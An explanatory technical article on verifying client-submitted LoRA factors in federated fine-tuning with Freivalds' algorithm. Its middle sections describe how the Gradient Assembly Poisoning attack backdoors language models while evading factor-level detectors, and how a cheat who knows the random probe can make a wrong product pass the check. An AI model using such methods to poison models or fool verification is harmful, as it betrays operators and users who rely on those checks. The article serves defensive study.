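# Checking the product of client-submitted LoRA factors with Freivalds' algorithm in federated fine-tuning, and what the check cannot catch

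## How federated LoRA fine-tuning works and what the server receives

Federated LoRA fine-tuning adapts one language model to data held by many owners, such as hospitals, companies or phone users, without collecting that data in one place. Each participant trains a small addition to the model on its own machine and sends it to a central server as two thin matrices, A and B, whose product, AB, is the change to the model. The server combines what the participants send and returns a new shared addition. A participant may be faulty or hostile, so the server's operator has reason to examine AB before using it, preferably without computing it, since AB is far larger than A and B together. A natural candidate is Freivalds' algorithm, a randomised test that checks a claimed matrix product by multiplying both sides by a random vector.

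### From federated learning to federated fine-tuning

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning to train models on phone data, such as typed messages and photographs, that was too private to upload. In each round of its algorithm, Federated Averaging (FedAvg), the server sends the current model to randomly selected devices, called clients. Each client trains the model for a while on its own data and sends back an update. The server takes a weighted average of the updates, giving weight n_i/n to a client that holds n_i of the n training examples. The data never leaves the client, but the model crosses the network in every round, and McMahan and colleagues treated that traffic as the main constraint.

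Fine-tuning means training an existing general-purpose model a little further on examples of a particular task. *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons for federating this work. Privacy laws such as the European GDPR restrict the pooling of personal data, and one owner's data is often too little. Models tuned locally scored up to 7% worse than federated ones on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But large language models make the traffic between clients and server much heavier. The survey cites a 2023 Cisco report that about 30% of edge devices still rely on 2G or 3G networks, at under 10 megabits per second. Even at 10 megabits per second, a model of seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about three hours to upload, once per round. Many clients also lack the memory to train a model of that size.

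### LoRA, rank and the running example

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, eases both problems. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave the weights of the original model frozen, meaning that training never changes them, and learn a correction to add on top. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with

W + AB,

where A is d by r and B is r by k. The shared inner dimension r is the rank, usually between 4 and 64, while d and k run into the thousands. The restriction is a real one, because AB can never have a matrix rank above r, whereas an unrestricted change to W could have any rank up to the smaller of d and k. Hu and colleagues conjectured that the changes needed to adapt a model have a low "intrinsic rank", and on GPT-3, with d = 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

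An input x passes through the adapted layer as Wx + A(Bx), so neither training nor inference requires computing AB. After training, the owner can add AB to W and run the model at its original speed. A starts at zero and B starts random, so AB is zero and the model is initially unchanged. Two conventions can cause errors when implementing a check. Hu and colleagues, like most later papers, write the product as BA, with the letters exchanged; the formulas below keep A as the tall factor and B as the wide one. LoRA also multiplies the product by a constant α/r, where r is the rank, before adding it to W. With rank 16 and α = 32, a common setting, the weights change by 2AB, so a server that measures the size of an update has to include this factor. The formulas below fold it into A.

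As a running example, let d = k = 4096 and r = 16. This width is ordinary for a language model, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses 4096 to illustrate how much larger these dimensions are than the rank. Each factor holds 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the two together hold 131,072. Their product holds 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216, or 128 times as many. In general the ratio is dk/(r(d + k)), so doubling the rank halves it. At four bytes per number, the factors take 0.5 MiB and the product takes 64 MiB.

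LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers, so adapting two square matrices of this width in each layer gives 64 pairs of factors. A server would need 4 gibibytes to store all 64 products for one client, compared with 32 mebibytes for the factors.

### One training round

*Towards Building the Federated GPT* (Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues, 2023) combines LoRA with FedAvg in a method called FedIT, for federated instruction tuning, which later work commonly uses as a baseline. Every client already holds the frozen model. At the start of each round, the server selects some of the clients and sends them the current global A and B for each adapted matrix. Each selected client i trains these factors on its private examples and uploads the resulting A_i and B_i. The server combines the uploads into a new global A and B, which are the starting point for the next round.

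Zhang and colleagues divided a public set of about 15,000 instructions among 100 simulated clients and selected five clients at random in each of 20 rounds. They adapted all the linear layers of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model at rank 8, which gave 17.9 million trainable parameters, or 0.26% of the model. Uploading these would take about half a minute on the slow connection above, compared with three hours for the full model.

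*A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (Franklin, 2026) counts the bytes that such systems transmit. For TinyLlama, a model of 1.1 billion parameters, with two matrices adapted in each of 22 layers at rank 16, one client sends 2,252,800 numbers per round, or 9,011,200 bytes, and receives as many. The experiment had ten clients, so the server receives about 90 megabytes per round. One of the two adapted matrices in each layer is far from square, so the A factors make up only 36% of the upload, and code that assumes d = k will fail on models like this one.

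One use of the method is in medical imaging. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues, 2026) simulated four clients using four public collections of chest X-rays from the United States, Vietnam and Spain. Each client sent about 1.13 megabytes per round. After five rounds, the mean AUC on five common findings had risen from 0.687 to 0.802, close to the 0.812 of a model trained on the pooled images. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect ranking. Mainstream software also supports federated LoRA fine-tuning. NVIDIA's *Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, part of the documentation for its FLARE framework, lists LoRA among the supported methods. In Flower's *fed legal llm*, an example application for legal text, clients train and exchange only the adapter parameters.

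Each client sends the server a pair (A_i, B_i) for every adapted matrix, along with a count of examples if the server weights clients by it. The client does not send the product A_iB_i. Freivalds' check tests whether AB equals some reference matrix C, which the ordinary protocol does not supply.

### Why the server averages A and B separately

In FedIT the server applies FedAvg to each factor on its own. With N clients of equal weight it computes

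Ā = (1/N) Σ A_i and B̄ = (1/N) Σ B_i,

and the shared model for the next round uses W + ĀB̄. This is factor averaging. The product of the two averages generally differs from the average of the clients' products, and the difference can be costly. When Poudel and colleagues merged four separately trained adapters in a single step, factor averaging gave a mean AUC of 0.684, slightly below that of the model with no adaptation at all. Averaging the products and compressing the result back to the original rank gave 0.781. They made this comparison only for a one-step merge, with one random seed, so the size of the gap over many rounds remains open.

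*Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma, 2024) explains the problem with averaging the products instead of the factors. The average of N products, each of rank r, can have rank up to Nr, so it no longer fits into one pair of rank-r factors, which the clients need to keep training efficiently. If the server keeps the larger rank, it grows by a factor of N every round. With three clients starting at rank 16, it would reach 48 after one round and 144 after two. The server can instead cut the average back to rank r with a singular value decomposition, which finds the closest matrix of that rank. Done directly, this means decomposing a full d by k matrix for every adapted layer. *FraQ* (2026) proposes a recompression method that aims to avoid this computation. Averaging the factors takes only additions and a division, on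 131,072 numbers per client in the running example.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that scalability and modularity are also reasons servers validate and aggregate each factor separately. Their attack, Gradient Assembly Poisoning, exploits this separation.

### What a malicious client can do

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard description of the attacker. An attacker who has taken over a client controls its data and training procedure, can alter the resulting weights before submitting them, and can change tactics from one round to the next. The attacker cannot control how the server combines the updates or how honest clients train. Under LoRA, a malicious client can therefore upload any two matrices of the right shapes, whether or not training produced them.

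The server honestly follows the protocol and sees each client's A_i and B_i individually, but never the client's data. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the server the same view. They assume that attackers are a minority of clients, but that the server doesn't know how many there are or what they are trying to achieve. Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered a less favourable case, in which a secure aggregation protocol reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. That server has no individual A_i and B_i to multiply, so it could run only other kinds of checks.

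The oldest protection is a norm bound: a limit on the size of a submitted factor or product, above which the server rejects or shrinks it. The usual measure of size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

‖M‖_F = √(Σ M_ij²).

In the running example, changing each of the 16,777,216 weights by 0.001 gives an update with a Frobenius norm of about 4.1. Changing a single weight by 4.1 gives the same norm, so the two updates can't be distinguished by norm alone. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested norm bounds on handwritten digits, with one attacker among the 30 clients in every round. Averaging dilutes each client's update about thirtyfold, so the attacker multiplied its update by about 30 to compensate, which tends to make the norm conspicuously large. Most honest updates had norms below 2. A bound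 of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, while a bound of 5 did not stop it. Later attackers learned to stay within the bound, and *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) concludes that norm bounds remain necessary against extreme updates but must be combined with other defences.

Such an attacker usually wants to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Sun and colleagues give the example of a text model that suggests one restaurant whenever someone types "my favorite restaurant is". The model behaves normally on other inputs, so a test of its general accuracy reveals little. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Chen and colleagues ran 20 rounds of federated LoRA fine-tuning with ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and no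 defence beyond plain averaging. One attack, designed to produce hostile, negative answers, succeeded on 92% of triggered prompts with LLaMA2-7B-Chat, while such answers appeared on only 3% of prompts without the trigger. With Mistral-7B, the same attack succeeded on 33% of triggered prompts.

### Two questions for the server

The low rank of the factors should reduce the computation needed to verify AB, since the server can multiply a random vector by B and then by A without forming the product. Whether the check takes little computation overall also depends on where the reference matrix comes from and how much rounding error the test must tolerate. Passing the check does not show that an update is safe, because a malicious client can submit factors that encode a backdoor even though their product is correct and modest in size. No published experiment appears to have run Freivalds' check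 on federated LoRA factors, so these conclusions about computation and safety rest largely on derivation, with support from experiments on related problems.

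## The attack that passes checks on each factor

Recent calls for servers to check AB stem from Gradient Assembly Poisoning (GAP), an attack that Dong and colleagues published on 2 January 2026. For example, a server that inspects the factors separately may limit how far each client's A and B lie from their respective averages. GAP keeps both factors within such limits in every round while the combined update drifts towards a harmful target.

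A small example shows why inspecting the factors separately can fail. Let d = k = 1 and r = 2, so that A is a row of two numbers, B is a column of two, and AB is a single number. One honest client submits A = (1, 1) and B = (1, 1), and another submits A = (1, −1) and B = (1, −1). Both products are 2. A malicious client submits A = (1, 1) and B = (1, −1), whose product is 0. Each of its factors is identical to one that an honest client sent, so no test of A alone or B alone could single this client out.

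### How the attack proceeds

The attacker first fine-tunes its own copy of the model offline to give wrong answers on chosen prompts and ordinary answers elsewhere. The resulting pair of factors is the target. The attacker then joins the federated training and in each round submits factors that move the shared averages as far towards the target as possible while the factors still look honest. It estimates the limits of what looks honest from what the server broadcasts. It needs no other client's data, and several malicious clients can do this without coordinating.

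The number of rounds matters because the attack shifts what the server treats as normal. Honest clients start each round from the latest average, which already contains part of the malicious shift, so their factors move too. Any limit measured from the average also moves. A limit on how far a client's AB may lie from the average product would have the same weakness.

Dong and colleagues present GAP as an attack on the product AB, but the objective that the attacker minimises doesn't include AB. The attacker moves the average A and the average B separately, each towards its own target. The factors therefore look harmless only when compared with other clients' factors from the same round. Limits on the factors also limit the norm of AB, so the attacker can change the direction of AB more freely than its norm.

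The paper argues that repeated rounds bring the shared model close to the target, because each round's optimisation problem is convex. Convexity lets the attacker find its best permitted submission in each round, but it doesn't guarantee that these submissions together bring the model close to the target, since the honest clients keep training it towards something else. The claim that the attack works therefore depends on the experiments.

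### What the attack did to five models

Dong and colleagues simulated ten clients, two of them malicious, and all ten took part in every round. They used Databricks-dolly-15k, a public set of 15,000 instructions and answers in eight categories, as training data and held back 10% of it for testing. They attacked LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, ChatGLM-6B, and the much smaller GPT-2. They applied LoRA to all the linear layers, with rank 8 for LLaMA-33B and rank 16 for the other models.

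The table below gives four of their measures, first without the attack and then with it. BLEU measures how much the wording of a response overlaps with that of a reference answer, from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so lower values indicate more fluent writing. The last column is the share of responses that the experimenters classed as explicitly malicious.

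| Model | BLEU | Perplexity | Grammar errors per response | Malicious responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.9 → 30.4 | 5.06 → 5.09 | 1.43% → 6.55% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.6 → 33.7 | 4.85 → 4.03 | 0.39% → 3.66% |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.0 → 38.0 | 5.11 → 5.32 | 3.13% → 5.13% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.3 → 70.1 | 3.90 → 13.26 | 0.32% → 5.60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 4.23 → 7.40 | 0.00% → 0.67% |

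These results do not fit well with the claims in the paper's abstract and introduction. The abstract reports that BLEU falls by up to 14.5%, which matches the fall from 0.83 to 0.71 that the introduction gives for LLaMA-13B. In the results table, however, LLaMA-13B's BLEU rises under attack, from 0.77 to 0.83. The 0.71 is LLaMA-7B's score under attack, so the claimed fall probably comes from comparing the wrong columns. The largest fall in the table is 25%, for ChatGLM, followed by 11% for LLaMA-7B.

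The abstract also reports that factual and grammatical errors increased by over 800%. For factual errors, the paper cites a rise of 833% in LLaMA-7B, whose rate of deviant responses on geography and engineering went from 0.81% to 7.56%. A few other rates rose by an even larger percentage, such as LLaMA-13B's on the same topic, which went from 0.25% to 3.79%. These percentages are large because all of the rates started below 1% and rose by a few percentage points. Grammar errors rose by at most 240%. The claim that the attack preserves "surface fluency" is hard to reconcile with perplexity, which rose by more than half in four of the five models and more than tripled in ChatGLM. The paper also describes 92.6% as the long-form response length that survives the attack. That figure is close to the average share of responses that had at least ten words and were mostly intact, which was also about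 92% without the attack.

The rise in malicious responses is better evidence that the attack works, because it occurred in all five models, by between 0.7 and 5.3 percentage points. But up to 3% of the clean models' responses were also classified as malicious, so the category includes responses that the attack didn't cause. Non-functional responses became rarer in every attacked model, which is unexpected for sabotage. The tables give single values without error ranges, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller differences is due to chance.

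Dong and colleagues attribute the stable BLEU of LLaMA-33B to the redundancy of large models. But this model also had half the rank of the others, and they state that a higher rank strengthens the attack, so the experiment can't separate the effect of redundancy from that of the lower rank.

GAP also needed fewer rounds than ordinary data poisoning, in which the attacker trains on corrupted examples. It reached the chosen level of success in 42 rounds instead of 82 on LLaMA-13B, and in 33 instead of 75 on ChatGLM. Nearly all of the attack's computation happens before federated training begins (about 3.5 GPU-hours for LLaMA-13B), and each round then adds less than a millionth of a GPU-hour.

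### Why the detectors missed it

Dong and colleagues tested three detectors, all of which examined the factors. A limit on each factor's norm caught none of the malicious submissions and raised no false alarms. FoolsGold, which looks for clients whose updates resemble one another over time, caught 1.2%, with 2.1% false positives. Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers along the main directions of variation, caught none and wrongly flagged 13.65% of honest submissions, or about one per round with eight honest clients.

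The result for the norm limit follows almost directly from the design, since the attacker chooses its factors to satisfy a limit of this kind. The limit of 2.5 standard deviations may have made detection impossible anyway. If the server calculates the standard deviation σ from the same ten submissions, the squared distances of the ten clients from their average add up to 10σ². Two attackers at equal distances can each account for at most 5σ², so neither can be more than √5 σ, about 2.24σ, from the average, which is within the limit however extreme their factors are. The same arithmetic would apply to a limit on AB, so a server with few clients should set its limit from earlier rounds or trusted training runs.

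FoolsGold was also poorly suited to the attack, because it is designed to find groups of colluding clients and the two attackers worked independently. The paper includes two-dimensional plots of the factors from ChatGLM at round 30, where the malicious clients lie among the honest ones. These plots are weak evidence, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two distorts the distances between points.

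None of the detectors examined the product AB, and the paper reports no norms for the malicious products. The experiments therefore support the claim that GAP can pass common checks on the factors, but they do not show whether a simple check on the product would have caught it, or whether the malicious products were even unusual in size.

### Later work on the attack

No one appears to have independently reproduced GAP. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, group it with attacks that make conspicuous changes, which distance and similarity checks can detect. That contradicts the detection rates above, but they did not run GAP and compared their own attack only with two older ones. Their attack extends the idea by defining a malicious update by its products rather than its factors, and by keeping its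 distance from the shared update and its similarity to other clients' updates within the honest range. A server that applied those two tests to AB would have difficulty detecting it. Unlike GAP, their attack requires the attacker to observe some of the honest clients' updates.

Chen and colleagues tested the defense FedGraph against five backdoor attacks that poison training data, but not against GAP. FedGraph compares the directions of clients' LoRA updates and relies on the assumption that malicious clients' updates resemble one another more than honest clients' updates do. It is unknown whether this holds for GAP attackers who act independently.

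Promptfoo's *LoRA Unverified Product Poisoning* (2026), an entry in a software vendor's vulnerability database, also recommends explicitly verifying the product AB and repeats the 14.5% and 800% figures. It lists GPT-4o and Llama 4 among the affected models, although Dong and colleagues tested neither.

### The proposal to monitor the product

The main defence Dong and colleagues suggest is composition monitoring, in which the server would verify AB as well as A and B, and analyse the combined update for malicious patterns. They do not specify a test, threshold or procedure, and they did not try the defence. They also suggest stricter checks on the layers most sensitive to small changes, such as the attention layers.

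Freivalds' check would pass a GAP submission because the malicious AB is the correct product of the submitted factors. To stop GAP, the server has to determine whether the product is acceptable, which is a different task from verifying that it was computed correctly.

The server also has to decide which product to examine. Dong and colleagues trace part of the attack's effect to cross terms, the products of one client's A with another client's B. These terms appear when the server multiplies the averaged factors, and they are absent from every client's own A_iB_i. *LoRango* (2026) describes a parallel in image generation, where pairs of complete LoRA adapters redirect a model when a user loads both. Matched pairs succeeded in about 98% of attempts, compared with 2.8% to 4.6% for adapters loaded alone. Inspecting each adapter's own product would not necessarily reveal such a pair.

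The closest later defence to composition monitoring comes from a team that overlaps with Cai's. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that multiplies each client's factors and subtracts the current shared product. A neural network then compares the resulting changes across groups of clients and over time, and gives inconsistent clients less weight. In a test with five honest and two malicious clients, the malicious ones soon received almost no weight, while all five honest clients kept theirs. FoolsGold also suppressed both attackers, but it shut out one honest client for most of the training.

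This is encouraging for checks on AB, but only indirectly. Li and colleagues did not test GAP. They describe the network in their experiments as receiving the same low-rank update that clients upload, so it is unclear whether the reported results used the full products. They also did not compare a version that examines products with one that examines factors, so the benefit of examining AB is unmeasured. After assessing the products, their server still averages A and B separately, which brings back the cross terms.

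Dong and colleagues warn that composition monitoring would give up part of LoRA's efficiency. The added work would fall on the server alone, because it already holds both factors and clients would upload nothing extra. With the direct method that Li and colleagues describe, forming one product takes d × k × r multiplications, or about 268 million in the running example. For 64 matrices and ten clients, the total is about 172 billion, roughly the arithmetic needed to run a seven-billion-parameter model on 25 tokens (word fragments) of text. The server can form and discard the 64-mebibyte products one at a time. Analysing the products may take more work than forming them, because the network in Li and colleagues' defence processes every entry of every product in each of its training steps. How much efficiency the server must give up therefore depends on which properties of AB it needs, and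 whether it can compute them from the factors without forming the product.

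## Running Freivalds' check and choosing what AB is compared with

Freivalds' algorithm, introduced by Rūsiņš Freivalds in 1977, checks whether AB equals a claimed matrix C without computing AB. The verifier draws a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. Since A(Bx) equals (AB)x, the verifier can multiply AB by x using only two matrix-vector multiplications, which takes far less work than computing AB. The two results always agree if the claim is true and differ at least half the time if it is false, so a few repetitions with new random vectors make it unlikely that an error goes unnoticed.

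### The algorithm and its error bound

The reference matrix C is d by k, like AB, and each random vector x, called a probe, has k entries. The check runs as follows:

1. Fix A, B and C, so that nobody can change them.
2. Draw x by setting each entry to 0 or 1 with equal probability.
3. Compute Bx, which has r entries, and multiply the result by A to get d entries.
4. Compute Cx, which also has d entries.
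5. Reject C if the two results differ anywhere. Otherwise accept it, or return to step 2 with a new x.

For a small example, let A be the column (1, 2) and B the row (3, 4). Their product has rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Suppose that someone claims a matrix C with rows (3, 4) and (6, 9), which is wrong in one entry. There are four possible probes:

| x | Bx | A(Bx) | Cx | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
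| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 6) | (3, 6) | pass |
| (0, 1) | 4 | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | fail |
| (1, 1) | 7 | (7, 14) | (7, 15) | fail |

Two of the four probes expose the error. The other two miss it because their second entry is zero, which multiplies the column containing the error by zero.

To see why the chance of missing an error is never above one half, let E = C − AB. The check passes exactly when Ex is zero. If C is wrong, E has at least one nonzero entry, say E_ij, and entry i of Ex is

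E_ij x_j + (the sum of E_il x_l over all l other than j).

Once every entry of x except x_j has been drawn, the sum in brackets is fixed, and only one value of x_j can bring the total to zero. Since x_j is 0 or 1 with equal probability, it takes that value at most half the time.

The same argument gives a much stronger bound if the verifier calculates with whole numbers modulo a prime p and draws each entry of x from all p possible values. Only one of those values can hide the error, so a probe misses it with probability at most 1/p. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this version for a check on an untrusted graphics processor. With the paper's prime, 2⁶¹ − 1, one probe misses an error with probability below 10⁻¹⁸. The probabilities multiply across independent probes, so t probes all miss an error with probability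 at most 2⁻ᵗ if the entries of x are zeros and ones, and at most p⁻ᵗ if they are drawn modulo p. Twenty probes of zeros and ones bring the chance below one in a million.

The modulus has to be prime. Ordinary 64-bit integers wrap around at 2⁶⁴, so an error of 2⁶³ in one entry disappears whenever x_j is even, which happens half the time. Xue and colleagues use the same error to show that a related check fails with such integers.

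LoRA factors are floating-point numbers, so a server must convert them to integers before using the stronger version. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for entire language models, letting a small computer verify an untrusted server's work. The system calculates modulo a 31-bit prime and uses integers chosen so that no result can wrap around. The conversion changed perplexity by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for Llama 4. A server can also keep the floating-point numbers and draw x from a normal distribution, but it must then allow for rounding error.

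The miss probability of one half is a worst case. If E has matrix rank q, a probe of zeros and ones misses it with probability at most 2⁻ᵠ, because Ex = 0 requires q entries of x to take the values determined by the other k − q. Replacing one rank-16 adapter with an unrelated one usually produces an error of rank 32, which a single probe would miss less than once in four billion attempts. An attacker trying to pass the check would therefore choose a rank-one error, such as a change to a single weight.

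Much of the later research is about using fewer random bits. Freivalds' algorithm uses n per probe for n by n matrices, and Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues review attempts to use fewer or none in *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory*. One earlier algorithm needs only about log₂ n bits, and their own needs even fewer if the verifier knows in advance that few entries can be wrong. These savings matter little to a server, which can generate the 4,096 bits (512 bytes) for a probe in the running example with almost no computation.

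### Why the probe must stay secret until C is fixed

The proof assumes that E was fixed before the verifier drew x. Someone who knows x beforehand can choose an error that cancels when multiplied by x. In the example above, a cheat who knew that x would be (1, 1) could claim a matrix with rows (8, −1) and (6, 8). The first row is wrong by 5 in one place and by −5 in the other, so the errors cancel and Cx is (7, 14), as it should be. Equal and opposite errors of any size would cancel in the same way.

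Publishing more probes would hardly help. Each probe adds one linear condition on each row of E, and a row in the running example has 4,096 entries, so an attacker who knew 20 probes would still have 4,076 independent directions in which to hide an error. Bennett and colleagues prove more generally that a fixed set of linear tests can rule out every error only if it contains at least as many equations as the matrix has entries.

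Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, carried out the attack on real hardware. They had designed a record of benchmark results that readers could verify offline, so they had to publish the seed that generated the probes. Using the seed, they corrupted a product by 50% of its norm without exceeding the check's tolerance. The same corruption also passed when it was present in four identical copies of the result, and comparing the copies did not expose it. They then generated the probe from a hash of the claimed product, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the product does. The relative difference between the two sides of the check rose from 0.0002 to 0.64, and the check rejected the product.

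If the probes are derived from a hash, an attacker can compute them too and keep trying different errors until one passes. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured such a search in a system where a hash selects which parts of a language model's computation to verify. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. At that speed, finding an error that passes 20 probes of zeros and ones would take about three and a half hours on average. A check with hash-derived probes should therefore use more of them, for instance 128, to make a missed error far less likely. Lim and Yong recommend that the auditor supply fresh randomness after the worker has committed to its answer.

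A federated server can easily store the upload first and then draw x from its own random number generator, since it is the verifier and nobody else has to repeat the check. It also has to use the same stored copy afterwards. Xue and colleagues save C to protected storage before the check and allow later steps to read only that copy, because a hostile machine could otherwise replace the matrix after it had passed. They apply the same rule to A and B, so that the system uses the product it verified.

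### The missing reference matrix

In the usual applications of Freivalds' check, the verifier already has A and B and asks someone else to multiply them. In Bennett and colleagues' example, Alice has little computing power, so she sends both matrices to Bob and wants to check the product he returns. *Slalom* (2018) uses the check to verify neural network layers computed by an untrusted processor, and *Secure Private and Adaptive Matrix Multiplication Beyond the Singleton Bound* (2021) applies it separately to each worker sharing a large multiplication.

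In federated LoRA, the untrusted party chooses A and B instead of claiming a value for their product. Freivalds' check tests whether AB equals a given matrix C, so the server would need to get C from another source. Dong and colleagues are right that the product is "never directly verified" in such systems, but an equality test doesn't help without a separate C, because the product of any two matrices a client sends is AB by definition.

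If the server computes C itself, it has already done the work that the check was meant to avoid. The check would not protect the server from its clients, but it could still catch a hardware fault in that computation. Alpay and Başaran cite studies of large data centres in which about one processor core in a thousand returned wrong results without reporting an error.

The server could instead require each client to send C along with the factors. A malicious client would then send the true product of its A and B, since the harm lies in AB itself and the client has no reason to lie about C. Freivalds' check never rejects a true product, so the client would pass however many probes the server used. The check would expose only a client whose C disagreed with its own factors, perhaps because of a software fault or a damaged transmission. An ordinary checksum would detect damage in transit with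 far less overhead.

Sending C would also undo LoRA's saving in traffic. In the running example, at 16 bits per number, each client would add 32 MiB to every 256 KiB of factors. With 64 matrices and a connection of 10 megabits per second, each round's upload would grow from 13 seconds to almost half an hour.

The server learns nothing new if it tries to avoid this by sending x to the client and asking only for the vector Cx. That reply is small, but the client can return A(Bx), which the server could calculate itself from the factors already submitted.

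The remaining option is for C to be the update an honest client would have sent. The server can't calculate that update without the client's private data. Honest clients with different data also produce different updates, so requiring AB to equal any one matrix would reject nearly all honest updates. The server can instead check whether AB lies within an acceptable range, using a measure of size or distance such as a norm computed from the factors.

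### What the check costs at low rank

Even with a reference matrix available, Freivalds' check saves much less on LoRA factors than on ordinary matrices. In the running example, one probe takes 16.9 million multiply-adds, compared with 268 million for forming AB. Computing Cx takes d × k, or 16.8 million, of the probe's multiply-adds, while computing Bx and A(Bx) takes 131,072 in total.

Computing AB takes r multiply-adds per entry of the product, while each probe of the check takes roughly one per entry of C. The check therefore reduces the work by a factor of about r divided by the number of probes. At rank 16, one probe takes about a sixteenth of the work, but 20 probes take 338 million multiply-adds, 26% more than computing AB. Computing AB and comparing it with C would also find every error with certainty, apart from rounding issues.

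The next table shows how the limit depends on the inner dimension when d = k = 4096. The last row is for ordinary multiplication of two square matrices.

| Inner dimension r | Multiply-adds to form AB | Multiply-adds for one probe | Most probes that cost less than forming AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67 million | 16.8 million | 3 |
| 16 | 268 million | 16.9 million | 15 |
| 64 | 1.07 billion | 17.3 million | 62 |
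| 4,096 | 68.7 billion | 50.3 million | 1,365 |

At rank 4, multiplying the factors takes less computation than running more than three probes, and three probes of zeros and ones can miss an error one time in eight. Calculating modulo a large prime avoids this problem because one probe is then enough, which keeps the saving close to a factor of r. But the server would first have to convert A, B and C to integers, and arithmetic modulo a 61-bit prime is slower than the floating-point arithmetic that graphics processors are built for.

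Counting multiply-adds also makes the check look faster than it is, because a processor may spend more time fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them. The server has to read all of C whether it runs probes or compares C with a freshly computed AB. Xue and colleagues warn that with small matrices, reading takes most of the time and the check can take longer than repeating the multiplication. They leave it off in every configuration they evaluate. Merbaum and colleagues describe the extreme case of multiplying a matrix by a single vector, where applying Freivalds' check directly takes as much work as the multiplication itself.

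Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports on a proof OpenAI released in November 2026 that multiplying two n by n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. By that result, checking a product takes strictly fewer operations than computing it, since a probe takes about n². The result does not help at low rank, where forming AB takes only r operations per entry.

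Most of the computation in a probe goes into multiplying the dense matrix C by x. If C is a product of two thin matrices, say A′B′ at the same rank, the server can compute A′(B′x) with as few multiply-adds as A(Bx). Twenty probes then take 5.2 million multiply-adds, compared with 537 million for forming both products. A server could use this to check that a program that converts adapters to another form has left their product unchanged.

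### Auditing a merge into the base weights

Freivalds' check is useful at the end of training, when the operator adds AB to the original weights W₀ to obtain a single matrix W′. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this merging as standard practice when deploying a model. In one run, keeping the adapter separate made text generation 24% slower. If the operator leaves the merge to a contractor, a cloud service or a program that it did not write, it can use the check to test whether W′ − W₀ equals AB, because it has all four matrices.

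The test has to include LoRA's scaling factor, which adapter files usually store separately from A. Writing it as s, the operator tests

W′x − W₀x = sA(Bx).

An audit of a complete model would proceed as follows:

1. Before the merge, save W₀, A, B and s, along with a list of the matrices that the adapter changes.
2. When the worker returns the merged model, save it where the worker can no longer alter it.
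3. For each matrix on the list, draw a new secret x.
4. Compute W′x − W₀x and sA(Bx), and reject the merge if they differ by more than rounding can explain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the chance of missing an error is low enough.
6. Compare all the other weights in the model with the originals, bit by bit.
7. Deploy the saved copy.

Step 6 is necessary because the probes examine only the listed matrices. A worker could merge the adapter correctly and plant a change elsewhere, for example in the embedding table. The saved W₀ must also come from a source the operator trusts. If the worker supplied both W₀ and W′, it could make the same change to each, and the change would cancel in W′ − W₀.

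The value of s needs care because some later systems use α/√r instead of α/r. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), which merges adapters for image tasks, uses α/√r at rank 64, which gives a scale of 8. With α/r the scale would be 1, so a program that assumed the original formula would apply only an eighth of the intended change. The audit would detect the error if the operator had the right value of s. If the operator's software made the same mistake as the worker's, the merge would pass.

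For the running example, one probe of a merge takes 33.7 million multiply-adds, because both W′x and W₀x involve a dense matrix. Subtracting W₀ from W′ once and probing the difference leaves only one dense product per probe. Even so, at rank 16, repeating the merge and comparing the results would take less arithmetic than 20 probes. Probing becomes more attractive when the worker merges several adapters at once, because their ranks add up. *Open Vision Banana* joins the factors of n adapters into a single pair of rank 64n, so four adapters would have an inner dimension of 256. With d = k = 4096, forming the product would take 4.3 billion multiply-adds, while 20 probes of the difference would take 377 million. *Open Vision Banana* verified its own merges by computing them a second way on three layers, where the largest discrepancy was about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Probes would reduce the arithmetic needed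 to extend such a test to every layer.

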